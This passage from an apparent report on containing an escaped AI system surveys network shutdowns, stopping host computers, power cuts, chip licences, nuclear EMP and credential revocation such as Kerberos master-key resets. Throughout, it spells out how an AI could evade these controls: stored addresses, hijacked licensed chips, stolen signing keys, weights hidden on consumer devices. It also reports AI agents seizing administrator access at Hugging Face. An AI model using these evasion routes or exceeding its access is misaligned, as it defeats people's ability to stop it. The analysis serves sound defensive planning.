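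Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave the most detailed estimate of the cost. In April he put direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect damage at $70–80 million, and said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses might lose their jobs. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports his figures alongside a similar estimate from the telecommunications minister, of $35 million a day in losses to the core of the digital economy. At the low end of Kolahi's range, direct losses over 86 days would come to about $2.6 billion. Both men made their estimates during a war, so it is hard to separate the effects of the shutdown from those of air strikes and a blockade. The estimates also leave out harm that isn't financial. People told Mint that they could not get their medical records or let relatives know where they were.

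Mehdi Omidvar, spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber, said of the country's paid-access scheme that there is no sense in reconnecting a shop while its customers are still offline. Any emergency list of exempt services would have a similar problem. A government that kept hospitals online during an AI emergency would also have to keep their suppliers, laboratories and payment systems online, and each addition would give the AI system another possible way around the shutdown.

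Iran's shutdowns show that a state can hold the traffic of some 90 million people near zero for almost three months. They are weaker evidence about containing an AI system, because the aim was to stop people communicating, and blocking 98% of traffic does that nearly as well as blocking all of it. An AI system could look for a machine or account on the approved list and send its commands through that. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also found that some networks that appeared to have survived the shutdown were connected through foreign providers, so their traffic bypassed the point where Iran was blocking it. And as long as the domestic network works, a host machine inside the country can still command other machines there. In January Iran also disrupted domestic networks and phone services, according to Filterwatch. Doing so would hamper an AI system much more, but would also cut off the telephones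 that responders need.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a cut is working. To anyone monitoring only the IPv4 routing tables, Iran would have looked mostly connected. After both shutdowns ended, internet-wide scans seemed to find about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of these to false replies from a device at Iran's international gateway. To verify a cut, responders would have to send test traffic across it from several places for as long as it lasted.

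Few countries could copy Iran's method quickly, because it depends on passing almost all international traffic through equipment that the state controls. In the United States, many private operators have their own connections abroad. Vermeer thinks that forcing all the American backbone companies to withdraw their routes might isolate the country. It is also unclear whether anyone could legally order them to do so.

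### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer examines three ways a government could try to shut down the internet worldwide, separately or in combination. The first uses BGP. A small group of companies, the Tier 1 providers, own the internet's backbone and can reach every other network through agreements to exchange traffic with each other free of charge. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable.

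A government would need to control almost all these companies at the same time. Nobody publishes a definitive list of them, and Vermeer expects that most are outside the United States. Automated monitoring would also detect a change on this scale and probably trigger filters or reverse it. As an alternative, Vermeer considers revoking the backbone companies' certificates in BGPSec, an extension that lets networks check routing announcements against certificates that trace back to five regional registries. This could make other networks reject the companies' routes, but only if those networks use BGPSec. In a nonrepresentative 2022 survey, only 15% of respondents had even reviewed or tested an early version.

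The second method uses the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. When someone types the name of a hospital's website, their computer requests the address from a server, usually their internet provider's. If that server has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server to find the directory for names with that ending, such as .org. It then uses that directory to find the hospital's own entry, and stores the answer for later requests.

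Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers through nearly 2,000 installations around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this makes DNS the easier target for a US government that has to act fast. The effect would be gradual, though, because other DNS servers would keep using their stored answers until these expired. He estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. Many network administrators also keep their own copies of the root file and could use them in the meantime.

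The third method is to disconnect the cables. Networks swap traffic at internet exchange points, physical sites that are often in large data centres. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. Submarine cables carry over 99% of intercontinental traffic, and more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement between countries, and even then traffic could move over satellites and the private links that large internet companies have built between their own networks.

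A partial physical cut looks much more achievable. A few exchange points, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, handle a disproportionate share of the traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of submarine cables, would disrupt a significant majority of traffic. The plan would need constant revision because networks keep making new connections. In the independent preprint *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) compared monthly maps of the links between networks from September 2024 to September 2026. After adjusting for growth, the number of links that crossed a fixed dividing line at some point in those two years was 1.5 to 1.6 times the number a single map would show.

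### How a cut can lock out its own operators

On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet. According to the company's account, engineers doing routine maintenance ran a command meant to check the capacity of its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. A checking tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers were set up to withdraw their BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centres, since this would normally mean a local fault. With the backbone down, every server lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes. The servers were still working, but nobody could reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

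The engineers then discovered that the outage had also disabled their remote access and many of the internal tools they would have used to repair it. They had to send people to the data centres, where the security measures that keep intruders out slowed them down. Once they reached the equipment, it was hard to change because Facebook had designed it to resist tampering. The outage lasted about six hours.

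Facebook had good conditions for a recovery. Its staff knew what had gone wrong, nobody was working against them, and telephones and the rest of the internet still functioned. After a deliberate shutdown of the whole internet, operators worldwide would be in Facebook's position at the same time. Each would need an out-of-band channel to its routers, or someone on site with written instructions. Vermeer points out that they would also have to coordinate the eradication of the AI system without the internet.

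A cut that is hard to undo has some advantage. If restoring a link takes a person on site, an AI system that has stolen the operator's passwords can't restore it remotely. If the operator keeps a remote channel for convenience, the AI system could find it. The safest arrangement is probably a physically separate channel that staff have to switch on by hand, though this would slow the recovery.

### What a partial cut can achieve

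Vermeer has two objections that apply even if a shutdown succeeds technically. First, it would contain the AI system without eradicating it. Second, a capable AI system may not need DNS, which Vermeer calls a solution to a human problem, or the usual routes. It could store numerical addresses in advance, and it might set up new routes through equipment it already controls.

The second objection is stronger for names than for routes, because any program can use a stored address without permission. A new route needs a working physical link and control of the routers along it, so an AI system could build one only where it already controlled the right equipment. It might manage this in some places, but it would reach far less than it could over the ordinary internet.

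Gruetzemacher replies that disrupting an AI system does not require a complete shutdown, though he concedes that the system would probably keep spreading around the world. Neither he nor Vermeer estimates how much a partial cut would slow it, but the delay seems to depend on how much data the AI system is trying to send. Suppose its model weights take up one terabyte. A copy would take about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days if the cut left only a link of 10 megabits per second. A 20-gigabyte model would take about four and a half hours over the slower link. A command to an infected router is so short that it would arrive almost at once over either link.

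A partial cut would therefore slow a large model's spread to new host machines but do little to stop it from using those it already controls. This makes cutting early much more valuable. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI system escapes in which it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up spare copies. If copying the model took days instead of minutes, that period could be considerably longer. A month later, if copies were already running on several continents, the same cut would mainly make it harder for them to work together.

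How to cut connections, and how much it helps, also depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial cases from accidental ones, in which many AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise and the resulting problems reinforce themselves. In an accidental case, cutting the connections may solve most of the problem, and he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange during a crash. Organisations and governments could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. An adversarial system would adapt, so he wants responders to make the cuts progressively more severe. He also warns that such a system may have spread to consumer devices that the authorities can't easily reach.

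Network cuts also hinder defenders, who need connections to download clean software and to share information, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did to find the source of the July intrusion. Vermeer's condition for using electromagnetic pulses against a rogue AI is that they harm the AI's efforts more than humanity's. The same test suits network shutdowns. A sudden global shutdown might well fail it, because people depend on the internet for so much and have had so little practice working without it. Smaller cuts are more likely to pass, especially where staff have prepared other ways to communicate, but copies of the AI already running on the disconnected machines can keep running as long as those machines have power.

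## Stopping the computers that run the AI system

If responders stop every machine hosting the AI system, malicious software on routers and laptops may keep following its last instructions, but no model will be left to send it new ones. Hosts are also the smallest group of machines responders must deal with, because few devices can run a large model.

### How much hardware a large model needs

The main obstacle is memory. A computer running a large model has to read billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). To do this quickly, it keeps all the parameters in fast memory next to its processors.

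Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator (a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models use), has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H100s would hold the weights, but running the model also takes memory for the text being processed, and H100s usually come in servers of eight. A realistic host is therefore two servers with 16 accelerators in total.

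Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the model fit on one server, probably with some loss of quality. Newer accelerators have more memory, so the model would need fewer of them. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory still has far too little.

This narrows the search to a certain kind of machine, but a large AI data centre has tens of thousands of accelerators, and responders might be looking for 16 of them. Accelerators process requests in batches, so those 16 could run many agents at once, and a swarm of several hundred agents doesn't need a separate host for each one.

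### Smaller models and split models

The argument from memory is much weaker for small models. A 20-gigabyte model fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, and the model in Guan and colleagues' worm needed only one graphics processor. If an AI system can do what it needs with a model of that size, it could run on gaming computers in people's homes.

An AI system could also split a large model across ordinary machines, each holding a few of its layers. Kimi K2 would need at least 63 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Every token would pass through all of them in turn, which would take about three seconds at 50 milliseconds per step. A 1,000-token answer, roughly a page and a half of text, would take more than 50 minutes. The laptops could work on many answers at the same time, so the total output might be fairly high, but each agent would react very slowly to the defenders' actions.

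Gruetzemacher describes a case in which slowness might not matter. An AI system hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it reassembles the model. He grants that the computation and delays might be excessive. Some evidence suggests that this general kind of distributed computing works, at least for smaller models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models were at most a hundredth of Kimi K2's size, and the start-ups had permission to use the machines.

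### The developer stops running the model

If the AI system runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can end the running jobs, refuse new requests and block access to the model's weights without anyone's permission. The commands take minutes. Finding everything that has to stop takes longer, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when it overlooked one version of the model family it was shutting down.

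Gruetzemacher thinks that, without significant new regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile AI system while the incident is still in Class 0, the mildest of his three classes. This class covers measures that disrupt no more than one data centre. He expects a large jump from Class 0 to the next class, because an AI system that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many places. He therefore wants developers to build automatic circuit breakers into their own systems.

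A developer may still hesitate to stop a widely used model, because doing so cuts off paying customers, some of whom may be using it to defend themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used language models to analyze its attack logs.

These methods do not work once the weights are on computers the developer does not control. The developer cannot send a stop command to a stolen copy on another company's server. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies people already have.

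### The cloud provider closes the account

A copy of the AI system running outside its developer's computers may be on rented machines. If so, the cloud provider can suspend the account, stop its servers and keep the disks for investigators. Ansari considers this deployable now, since providers already close accounts routinely. Once the provider knows which account to close, it could probably do so within minutes.

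Providers can look for the account in their records of accelerator type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic. Software that classifies workloads from such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their workloads. A host machine may also do no training, because it only has to run a finished model, as thousands of legitimate customers do.

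Identity checks might stop an AI system from renting machines under a false name. A US executive order of 2023 set out such checks for foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The order also required providers to report clusters capable of more than 100 billion billion operations per second, which is between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on how one counts. That rule was designed to catch the training of frontier models and would not cover the host in the example above, which needs 16 H100s.

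Better checks would still leave ways around them. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among several others or move to a country with laxer rules. An AI system that has broken into a real customer's account avoids the identity check, because the customer has already passed it.

If responders know which cloud region the AI system is in but not which account it is using, the provider could stop every accelerator there. Gruetzemacher puts this in Class 1, for measures that significantly restrict critical infrastructure. It would work on rented machines in that region but not on privately owned servers, and it would interrupt service for every other customer using those machines.

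### Cutting the power

If the owner of a host can't or won't stop it, the next step is to cut its power. Staff inside a data centre can do this in seconds. It is harder for a utility acting from outside, because large data centres have batteries that take over immediately and diesel generators that start soon afterwards, often with fuel for a day or more. Someone also has to go in and stop the generators, or the AI system can keep running on their power.

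Power to a data centre also depends on computers, which an AI system might control. Gruetzemacher therefore wants all large-scale generation and distribution equipment to have a physical shutdown that people control and that cannot be bypassed through a network. Turning the equipment back on would take two people, each proving their identity in person. This requirement matters as much as the shutdown itself, because an AI system that could restore the power remotely would be stopped only temporarily.

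Losing power clears a server's working memory but leaves the model weights on its disks. A server set to restart automatically may load the model again as soon as the power returns. Responders need to remove the disks or disconnect the server from its network before then.

Power use can also help to find hosts, but mainly the big ones. According to Ansari, energy records and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres, though they can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Two servers, each with eight H100s, together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as 16 American homes use on average. That would be easy to miss in the electricity bill of a factory or university.

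If responders know which area the computers are in but not which building, they could cut power to the whole area, including its hospitals and water pumps. Gruetzemacher reserves widespread power shutdowns for Class 2, the most severe of his classes, because they could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He suggests that authorities use each class of measure only when the incident's harm is on roughly the same scale as the measure's. This rule is reasonable but hard to follow, because if authorities wait until the damage is that large, the AI system may have spread to places where a power cut no longer stops it. They would have to act on a forecast of the damage, but he also wants very high confidence before anyone takes a Class 2 measure.

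A government can order its own utilities to disconnect a building, but it has to persuade another government to disconnect a facility abroad, and that government may not believe the threat is real. Vermeer briefly considered physical strikes on power and computing facilities, but dropped them from his analysis because they would be difficult to carry out globally.

### Chips that stop without permission

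All the measures described so far require someone to find the host, or at least its approximate location. Some researchers propose chips that stop by themselves unless they keep receiving permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares this permission, or licence, to a temporary password. Each licence allows a set amount of computing work, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another.

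The most detailed hardware design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He chose a dead-man's switch, which acts when a signal fails to arrive, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that may be shielded and offline. His design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, and works as follows:

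1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

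The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100. To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

Chips with embedded off-switches don't exist yet. In April 2026, Ansari rated the switches as still needing research and development, his category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, the switches would be in general use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that until then, a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity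 would remain outside any such scheme, because older chips will go on working.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie proposed a quicker plan of putting the licence check in firmware, which manufacturers could update on chips they had already sold. He thought a proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case the check could be in use within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the security features the plan needed. More than two years later, the main obstacle seems to be that no government has required the check and chip owners have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

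#### Would licences stop a rogue AI?

Petrie's hardware design is meant to resist people who physically possess the chips, such as a smuggling operation with a billion dollars. An AI system that acts only through networks can't probe a circuit or aim a laser at it, so it is easier to resist in that respect, though it might be harder to resist in others.

The main difficulty is that an AI system on a hijacked server would be using chips whose owner has a valid licence. Petrie expects owners to automate most renewals, so the server would keep requesting them and the regulator would keep granting them. To stop the AI system, the regulator would have to know which chips it was using, or stop licensing everyone's chips. Licences are therefore better at disabling stolen chips than licensed chips that an AI system has hijacked.

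The AI system also needs far fewer chips than the hardware scheme is designed to control. The scheme aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but human accomplices who unlocked just 16 H100s, through slow and expensive work, would have enough for a host like the one above.

Withholding licences also takes time to work. Petrie suggests making each licence valid for several days, for example, so that an ordinary network failure doesn't stop everybody's chips. During those days, an AI system could keep working and copy itself elsewhere. Under the firmware scheme, an owner could also stockpile unused licences, unless the regulator required proof that the chip had used up its last licence before issuing more.

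The worst failure would be theft of the authoriser's private key. An AI system with that key could issue itself unlimited licences. If it destroyed every copy of the key, it could permanently disable the chips people were using to defend themselves. Petrie's precautions include keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

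Licences would be much more effective combined with a power cut. In Petrie's hardware design, the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so even a brief cut would leave every chip in a building unable to restart without a new licence. The operator could then check each server before applying for its licence.

#### Slowing chips down and locating them

A less drastic idea is to slow a chip instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an older Nvidia accelerator and restricted its memory system in various ways. Cutting certain resources to an eighth of their normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in less than a tenth of a millisecond. An AI system slowed to a fifth of its normal speed would still be running, and could make up the loss if it found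 five times as many chips. But a mistaken slowdown does less harm than a mistaken shutdown, so responders could slow chips on suspicion alone. The signal to slow down still has to reach the chip, which is why Petrie preferred a dead-man's switch.

Chips that report their location are closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

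The US Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling to China, is the main attempt to make something like this compulsory. The version that a House committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress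 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it was not yet law. Knowing where chips are would help responders find the right building, but somebody would still have to stop the chips.

### What an AI system depends on to survive

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale, which he calls its survival dependencies. He orders them roughly by how much harm people would suffer from shutting them down, starting with the least:

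- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the industry that makes equipment
- power generation and distribution

Containment denies the AI system one or more of these. Some of them may be enough on their own to keep it running in one region, so a measure that ends its global reach might leave part of it running locally.

The five matter on very different timescales. A host stops as soon as it loses electricity. Without factories to make new accelerators, the AI system would lose computing capacity only as the old ones failed, which could take years. Without robots, it would also need people to replace broken disks and refuel generators, and those people can refuse once they know what they are maintaining. Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should need regular cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control, enforced by a check in hardware or firmware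 that software can't override. This would be easier to introduce before robots are common than to retrofit afterwards.

His Class 1 measures, such as shutting down computing clusters, work only if the AI system can't survive without infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control. They might not stop a system that had spread to consumer devices.

### Electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme proposal is to explode a nuclear weapon high over the Earth to destroy the computers' electronics. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. Vermeer examines this proposal because it is one of the few measures that a single country might use quickly and with global effect.

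At its peak, the pulse has a field strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a piece of wire one centimetre long. The weapon generally has to explode below an altitude of 100 kilometres for the pulse to reach that strength on the ground. The pulse may then affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three quarters of the peak. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations.

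As a deliberately extreme example, Vermeer supposes that a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land needs a strong pulse, which would take about 150 detonations. They couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere has to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

He sets four conditions for using this method. The pulse has to damage enough of the electronics the AI system relies on. The attacker needs enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. The attack has to hurt the AI system more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. And other nuclear-armed states must not respond with a massive nuclear strike.

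It is doubtful that an electromagnetic pulse would damage the computers in a data centre. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the real effect probably can't be known without setting off a weapon. Equipment attached to long cables, such as that in the power grid, is the most vulnerable. The pulse might therefore stop a data centre mainly by cutting off its electricity, but the backup generators would then start if they had survived.

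Vermeer assumes that a country could have enough weapons to hit a limited set of known sites, such as all the data centres in one nation. A global attack would probably need hundreds of weapons.

The harm to people could also be greater than the harm to the AI system. People would lose power, telephones and computers over huge areas, and would need all of them to deal with whatever remained of the system. If the system had shielded robots or backup copies, it might recover before people did. A switched-off disk in a well-built storeroom could easily survive with the system's weights intact.

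Retaliation may be the hardest problem to solve. To any other government, the launch would look like the start of a nuclear war, and Vermeer thinks even friendly countries might respond. The attacker would have to explain its intentions in advance and be believed, perhaps while the AI system was interfering with communications or sending false messages.

Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a global attack. If responders know where the hosts are, he prefers a measure such as cutting power to the data centres or the region. If they don't know, even the 150 detonations in his example would leave nine tenths of the world's land without a strong pulse.

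## Revoking credentials and cryptographic keys

An AI system with a stolen administrator password can control a company's servers from a machine that nobody has found. The company can shut it out by revoking the password. Revocation changes what the company's own systems accept, so it works wherever the AI is running and however many copies of it hold the credential, except on systems that the change does not reach.

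### How a revocation takes effect

Some systems check a credential with its issuer every time somebody uses it, while others check it without contacting the issuer. Suppose an employee's password leaks. A technician sets a new one in the company's directory, the central database of accounts, and the old password stops working at the next login because every login goes through the directory. But the employee's browser also holds a session token, a string of characters that a website issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to retype the password for each page. An intruder who copied the token can use the website without the password.

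If the website checks each token against a central list, a technician can delete the token's entry, and the next request that uses it will fail. Many tokens instead carry the user's name, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, and the website checks only those. Changing the password does not invalidate the signature, so the token works until it expires, often about an hour later.

| Credential | Who revokes it | How the change reaches the systems that accept it | What happens if they cannot check |
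|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The account's owner or an administrator | Each login goes to the directory, which holds the new password | The login usually fails, but an offline laptop may accept the last password it stored |
| Session token | The service that issued it | The service deletes it from its list, or waits for it to expire | A self-contained token works until it expires |
| API key (a password that one program uses to reach another) | The service that issued it, usually at the customer's request | The service compares each request with its own records | The service normally refuses the request |
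| Machine identity (a certificate or account that belongs to a program or device) | The company's internal certificate authority or its cloud provider | A published list, or a refusal to renew | Many systems accept it until it expires |
| Web certificate | The certificate authority that signed it | Published lists, and lists that browser makers send out | Most browsers accept it |
| Code-signing key | The certificate authority that certified it or, for software that starts before Windows, Microsoft | Published lists and operating-system updates | The computer usually runs the software |

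Canceling an API key is quick, but replacing it is slow. Normally, a technician creates a new key, installs it in every program that uses the old one, and then deletes the old one. In an emergency she has to delete the old key first, and each of those programs stops working until somebody updates it. If nobody has kept a list of the programs that use the key, she has to identify them as they fail.

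The check for revoked certificates is weaker on the web. A certificate authority verifies who controls a web address and then signs a certificate for it. To revoke a certificate, the authority adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list. For years browsers checked by contacting the authority, and most loaded the site anyway if they got no answer. Otherwise, a fault at the authority would have taken down all its customers' sites. But an intruder who can divert traffic to a fake site can usually block that check too. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared such checks in 2012 to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome and Firefox now rely mainly on lists that their makers send out in advance, which an intruder can defeat only by blocking the browser's updates.

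When a certificate authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it can also set the date from which signatures no longer count. Windows compares this date with the signed timestamp that software makers usually have a separate service add to each signature, so that the software will still be accepted after the certificate expires. If the revocation date is later than the theft, Windows goes on accepting software the intruder signed in between, and if it is too early, Windows rejects legitimate software on every customer's machine.

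### An intruder in the directory server

Suppose the intruder has reached the directory server in the office with a thousand laptops. The server probably runs Microsoft's Active Directory, the most widely used login system in company networks according to CISA (2024). Attackers routinely target it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which six government agencies wrote together, covers 17 common ways of attacking it.

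An employee types his password once, in the morning. The directory server checks it and sends his laptop a ticket encrypted with a master key that only the directory servers should have. When he opens a shared folder, the laptop sends this ticket back to the directory server, which decrypts it and issues another ticket for the file server. WithSecure's *Keeping the attackers out* (2022) explains that the file server then checks its ticket locally, using a key derived from its own account's password.

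An intruder with a copy of the master key can write a ticket in the name of any employee, including the chief administrator. The directory server accepts the forgery because it decrypts correctly. Changing all thousand employees' passwords would not affect the intruder, because no step after the morning login uses a password. A genuine ticket lasts 10 hours by default, but Semperis, a company that sells protection for Active Directory, says a forged one can be given a lifetime of up to 10 years. OpenAI's agents gained a similar power in July 2026 when they found a signing key.

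The master key comes from the password of a special account named KRBTGT. Resetting that password creates a new key, but the account keeps its two most recent passwords so that tickets issued just before a change don't all fail at once. After one reset, the account still holds the stolen key, so forged tickets keep working until a second reset removes it.

The technician should work in this order:

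1. She cuts the intruder off from the directory servers and rebuilds any that it altered. Commvault's *Manual Runbook Steps for Active Directory Forest Recovery* includes a check that none of the old directory servers is still present, because contact with them can bring the corruption back.
2. She confirms that the directory servers are copying changes to one another. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* (2025) lists this as preparation for the resets.
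3. She resets the master key.
4. She waits at least 10 hours, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires. By then every genuine ticket made with the old key has expired.
5. She resets the master key again.
6. She changes the passwords of administrators, services and ordinary users, and those that link this directory to other companies' or departments' directories.

If she skipped the first step, the intruder could copy each new key as she created it. If she changed the administrators' passwords before the second reset, the intruder could use a forged ticket to change them again.

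The stolen key still works during the 10-hour wait. The *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* from FRSecure, a security consultancy, also describes doing two resets in quick succession, which invalidates every existing ticket at once. Staff then have to restart application servers, which may destroy evidence, and the directory servers may fall out of sync. FRSecure advises against ever doing this. That advice is sensible if a network cut has already separated the intruder from the directory, but less convincing if the intruder is an AI system running inside the network. OpenAI's agents did not take much longer than 10 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a day of failed logins may do less harm than leaving the stolen key working for 10 hours.

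Some access survives even the second reset. The file server checks tickets locally, so a ticket the intruder obtained earlier may work there for up to 10 more hours. An intruder who has copied the file server's own key can forge tickets for that server without involving the directory, which is why the last step includes services. Microsoft warns that resetting the master key is only part of a recovery and will probably not by itself keep out an attacker who has already succeeded once.

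### Short-lived credentials

With credentials that expire quickly, responders do not need to get a revocation to every system. If a credential is valid for a time L and its issuer stops renewing it at time t, the intruder's newest copy expires by t + L. If many machines renewed their credentials at evenly spread times, those credentials have L/2 left on average at time t. Systems need only a working clock to check the expiry date, so they reject expired credentials even on a network that responders have disconnected.

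Expiry doesn't stop an intruder that can renew the credential under another name, or that holds the issuer's signing key and can choose its own expiry date, as with the 10-year ticket. It ends only that one credential, so an intruder that has used the credential to create its own administrator accounts, as OpenAI's agents did, no longer needs the original login. Windows also keeps accepting timestamped software after the signing certificate expires.

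In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of web certificates in stages. It also reduced how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that a customer controls a web address.

| Date of issue | Longest certificate lifetime | Longest reuse of an address check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
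| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The total matters if an intruder takes over a company's web address for an hour and passes the check in that time. After the company recovers the address, the authority may still issue the intruder a new certificate on the last day the check counts, and that certificate runs for its full lifetime. The company can shorten the period by telling the authority to stop, but it first has to find out which authority the intruder used. The new limits also take time to have an effect, because a certificate issued under the old rule on 14 March 2026 can last until mid-April 2027.

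Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates automatically, already offers certificates that last about six days. Industry rules let authorities leave revocation information out of such short-lived certificates, because the certificates expire about as fast as a revocation would spread.

Short certificate lifetimes make owners more dependent on the issuer being available. If owners renew when a third of the lifetime is left, a 47-day certificate allows for an outage of about 16 days, and a six-day certificate for only two. A company using six-day certificates could find that its websites' certificates had expired when it reconnected after the three to five days offline that CISA recommended following the SolarWinds intrusion. In a national shutdown as long as Iran's 86 days, even 47-day certificates would expire unless an authority inside the country kept issuing replacements.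 Governments planning network cuts would need to decide beforehand which issuers to keep running and how to protect them.

### Mass revocations of web certificates

On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, estimated that about half a million certificates were at risk. Each owner had to fix the software, create a new key, obtain a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate.

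Many owners patched the Heartbleed bug but did not replace or revoke their certificates. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang et al., 2014) found that three weeks after the bug was announced, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, because people were doing the work by hand. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) reported that 14% of the popular sites that replaced their certificates in the first month reused the same private key, so an intruder who had stolen that key could still impersonate them.

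The revocations that did happen strained the certificate revocation lists. When the web-services company Cloudflare revoked its customers' certificates, one certificate authority's list grew from 22 kilobytes to 4.9 megabytes, and browsers worldwide had to download it.

The owner of a web address can publish a record of which authorities may issue certificates for it. On 29 February 2020, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found a bug in how its software checked these records. If a request covered several addresses, the software could check one of them several times and skip the others. The bug affected 3,048,289 certificates, 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's certificates in use, and industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. By the deadline, customers had replaced about 1.7 million, which Let's Encrypt revoked. It left most of the rest in place because revoking them would have broken too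 many websites. All of them would expire within 90 days, so they would soon stop working even without being revoked.

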